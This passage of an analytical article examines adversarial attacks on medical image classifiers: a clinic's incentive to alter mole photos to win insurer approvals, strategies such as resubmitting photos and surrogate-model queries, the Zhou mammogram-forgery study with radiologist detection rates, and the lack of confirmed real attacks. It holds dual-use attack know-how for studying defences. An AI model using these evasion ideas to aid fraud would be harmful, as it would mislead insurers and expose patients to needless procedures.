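The *Science* article's example of mole removal shows how the party that submits an image can gain by altering it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer pays for a removal only if its melanoma classifier scores the clinic's photograph above 0.5. The clinic earns $200 per removal and sees 1,000 harmless moles a year. If the classifier's specificity is 90%, it would mistakenly approve 100 removals from unaltered photographs, worth $20,000 to the clinic. If the clinic altered every photograph and 60% of them passed, it would earn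 $120,000. The temptation to perform unnecessary procedures is real. The preprint mentions a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 of them.

The simplest fraud for the clinic is to send a photograph of someone else's melanoma, and Finlayson and colleagues expect fraudsters to start with this. The insurer can compare each photograph with earlier ones of the same patient and search past claims for the same lesion. According to the preprint, skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images are often as distinctive as fingerprints. A faint perturbation of the patient's own photograph leaves those features in place, so the photograph still matches the patient.

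A clinic could also photograph the mole several times and send the picture most likely to pass. If each of ten photographs had an independent 10% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 65%. Pictures of the same mole resemble each other, so the real figure would be lower. Finlayson's FAQ suggests that many doctors who would refuse to send a fake image would be comfortable choosing among several real ones or rotating the picture.

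A computed perturbation is harder to produce. The clinic doesn't know the weights of the insurer's model, so it would need a good surrogate model or many queries. Each claim can serve as a query, but the process is slow, and every refusal leaves a record under the clinic's name.

The insurer can also have a dermatologist audit the photograph, and a laboratory can examine the removed tissue. The dermatologist would see a harmless mole, so according to the preprint, attackers would probably choose borderline cases, where experts disagree anyway. If one clinic's approved moles turn out to be harmless far more often than those from other clinics, the insurer has grounds to investigate even without examining the photographs.

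### Aren't there easier ways?

In Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019), the Stanford radiologist Matthew Lungren called these scenarios a bit far-fetched. "There are a lot of easier ways to defraud the system, frankly," he said. Someone able to alter an image inside a hospital could often swap it for another, edit the written report or shut the system down. Finlayson agrees about violent attacks. He told Axios there are far more effective ways to kill a person, and he writes in his FAQ that few people seem motivated to hack pacemakers, though this has been possible for more than a decade.

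Criminals' behaviour supports Lungren. In 2024 a ransomware gang attacked Synnovis, a company that runs laboratory services for the NHS, and disrupted patient care without needing to fool a classifier. According to Computer Weekly's *Scale of Synnovis breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward*, the attack led to thousands of cancelled appointments and procedures, and the gang later published more than 400 gigabytes of stolen data. The Record reports that one trust counted 122 patient safety incidents involving incorrect, missing or late test results. Another counted more than 11,000 cancelled appointments, and a third recorded no harm, though the trusts measured the effects differently.

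The objection is much weaker in the mole example, because the clinic took the photograph and can alter the file before sending it, without breaking into anything. The clinic can't edit the classifier's answer, which the insurer's computer produces, and disabling that computer wouldn't get the claim paid. Of the three easier methods, only the swap is left, and identity checks can catch it.

| Setting | Who supplies the image | Who relies on the model | Is an evasion attack worth the trouble? |
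|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital triage, attacked from outside | The hospital | The same hospital | Rarely; an intruder can do more damage in simpler ways |
| Hospital triage, attacked by an employee | The hospital | The same hospital | Rarely; the employee may be able to change the report or the order of the queue |
| Approval of a procedure, no identity check | The clinic | The insurer | No; a swapped image is easier |
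| Approval of a procedure, with identity checks | The clinic | The insurer | Possibly |
| Drug trial with software-measured results | The company running the trial | The regulator | Possibly, if someone checks that the scans come from the right patients |
| Remote consultation | The patient | The clinic or insurer | Seldom; few patients could compute a perturbation, and many could find another picture |

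However, the settings that favour the attack may be uncommon. In his 2019 FAQ, Finlayson called attacks on images hypothetical because he could find no insurer or regulator that used image classifiers for approvals. He expected this to change, and seven years later it may have. Insurers were already using machine learning on billing claims, so the motive to attack in 2019 was strongest for billing codes and text. The experiments that showed the largest losses of accuracy, however, used images.

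### Five radiologists and the altered mammograms

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) tested whether altered mammograms could fool both a classifier and radiologists. The study used 4,346 images from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed breast cancer. The researchers trained one generative adversarial network to insert signs of cancer into healthy mammograms and another to remove them from cancerous ones. In this type of network, one part makes images while another learns to tell them from real ones, so the fakes become more convincing during training.

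The classifier had an AUROC of 0.82 on unaltered test images. At a decision threshold of 0.5, it got 363 of 438 right, and the altered versions changed its answer in 251 of those 363 cases (69.1%). Removing cancer from the image changed the answer in 42 of 44 cases, and inserting it did so in 209 of 319.

These changes are larger than a small perturbation, since the networks had no fixed ε and altered the tissue on which the diagnosis depends. If a tumour has been removed from the image, a classifier that answers "healthy" has classified the image correctly, even though the patient still has the tumour. When Zhou's group scored the altered mammograms according to what they now appeared to show, the AUROC was 0.94, higher than on the real ones. The 69.1% therefore reflects the quality of the forgeries more than any fragility in the classifier, and adversarial training against small perturbations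 would be unlikely to help.

Five breast radiologists labeled each of 436 images, half of them altered, as real, not real or unsure. They then studied 100 training examples, each showing an original image, its altered version and the difference between them. Finally, they labeled 440 new images, half of them altered.

| Reader (years of experience) | Altered images spotted, before training | Altered images spotted, after | Genuine images recognised, before training | Genuine images recognised, after |
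|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |
| Average | 46% | 49% | 83% | 78% |

The averages suggest that the training achieved very little, although Zhou and colleagues say it showed promise. The share of altered images that readers spotted rose by three percentage points, but the share of genuine images they recognised fell by five. Only Reader 3 clearly improved. Reader 2 caught more altered images but also doubted more genuine ones, which could mean that the training only made her more suspicious. After the training, Reader 5 rejected genuine images more often than altered ones.

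The researchers think hospitals could tolerate some false alarms in exchange for catching more attacks, but that is doubtful if attacks are rare. Reader 4, who was the best at spotting fakes, failed to recognise about 5% of genuine mammograms as genuine. At that rate, a clinic that reads 10,000 mammograms a year would have about 500 needless queries.

These rates could be higher or lower in a clinic. The readers knew they were looking for fakes, and half the images were fake. But they saw the mammograms at reduced resolution and without the patient's earlier scans or clinical notes, which Zhou's group says can help expose an image that doesn't belong. In another study, *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, nine cardiologists did no better than guessing when they tried to tell wholly synthetic heart scans from real ones.

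### When the tumour is still in the picture

Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025) warn in *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology* that radiologists may be unable to perceive an attack. That is probably true of small perturbations, since Han's clinicians picked out only 62% of the smoothed heart tracings even with the original beside the altered version. But a small perturbation doesn't hide a tumour from a radiologist who is looking for disease. MedFocusLeak, for example, leaves the diagnostic part of the image untouched. Zhou and colleagues argue that experts may easily catch such attacks because the model's answer conflicts with what they can see.

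Fooling both the model and the doctor is difficult. A faint perturbation is hard to see but leaves the disease visible to the doctor. Painting the disease out can deceive the doctor too, but the forgery must be convincing, and Bortsova and colleagues consider such forgeries harder to make and control.

A doctor is a safeguard only if they look at the image and trust their own reading over the model's. Zhou's group asked the radiologists whether images were real but didn't ask for a diagnosis, so the study can't show how often they would overrule a confident wrong answer. Some models also predict things that a doctor can't easily check by eye, such as a patient's risk of dying within four years, so a wrong prediction may not conflict with anything visible.

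Even a doctor who catches the mistake may not suspect an attack, because classifiers make ordinary errors every day and a tumour missed because of an attack looks like one of them.

### Has it ever happened?

In March 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote in *Science* that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019) said that adversarial examples in general had not yet had a significant effect outside research. A brief web and news search in October 2026 found no confirmed evasion attack on a medical AI system in clinical use. The search didn't cover incident databases or regulators' files on faulty devices, which could contain a documented case.

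One unconfirmed report, AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026), describes an attack on chest X-ray software at an NHS trust in the east of England, affecting an estimated 340 to 400 images over about six weeks. The article doesn't name its author, the trust or the software's maker, and the search found no confirmation elsewhere. Its account also seems inconsistent, because it describes perturbations designed to produce confident negative answers but says the maker noticed the attack because too many scores fell in the middle of the range. Without better evidence, the reported attack shouldn't count as a real incident.

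The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no attacks have occurred. A ransomware gang has to reveal its attack to collect a ransom, but someone committing fraud with altered images has reason to hide it. If nobody kept the original image or digitally signed it at the scanner, investigators may have nothing to check the altered one against. An insurer that discovered the fraud might also prefer not to publicise it.

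Hospitals can be slow to establish the facts even after an attack that everyone noticed. Synnovis took nearly 18 months to complete its investigation and begin telling NHS organisations whose patients' data the gang had stolen. Monitoring is uneven as well. IBTimes UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases* (2026) reports that practices vary among NHS trusts, which have investigated 2,914 breaches of patient data since 2021 and referred 409 to the regulator. (Not every breach requires a referral.)

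The lack of publicly reported attacks rules out little. Suppose each separate attack had a 5% chance of someone recognising it and making it public. The chance that none became public would be 60% for ten attacks, but less than 1% for a hundred. If each attack had only a 1% chance of becoming public, there would be a 37% chance that none of a hundred did. Nobody knows the true chance, and it is probably lower for a clinic altering its own photographs than for an intruder in a hospital's network.
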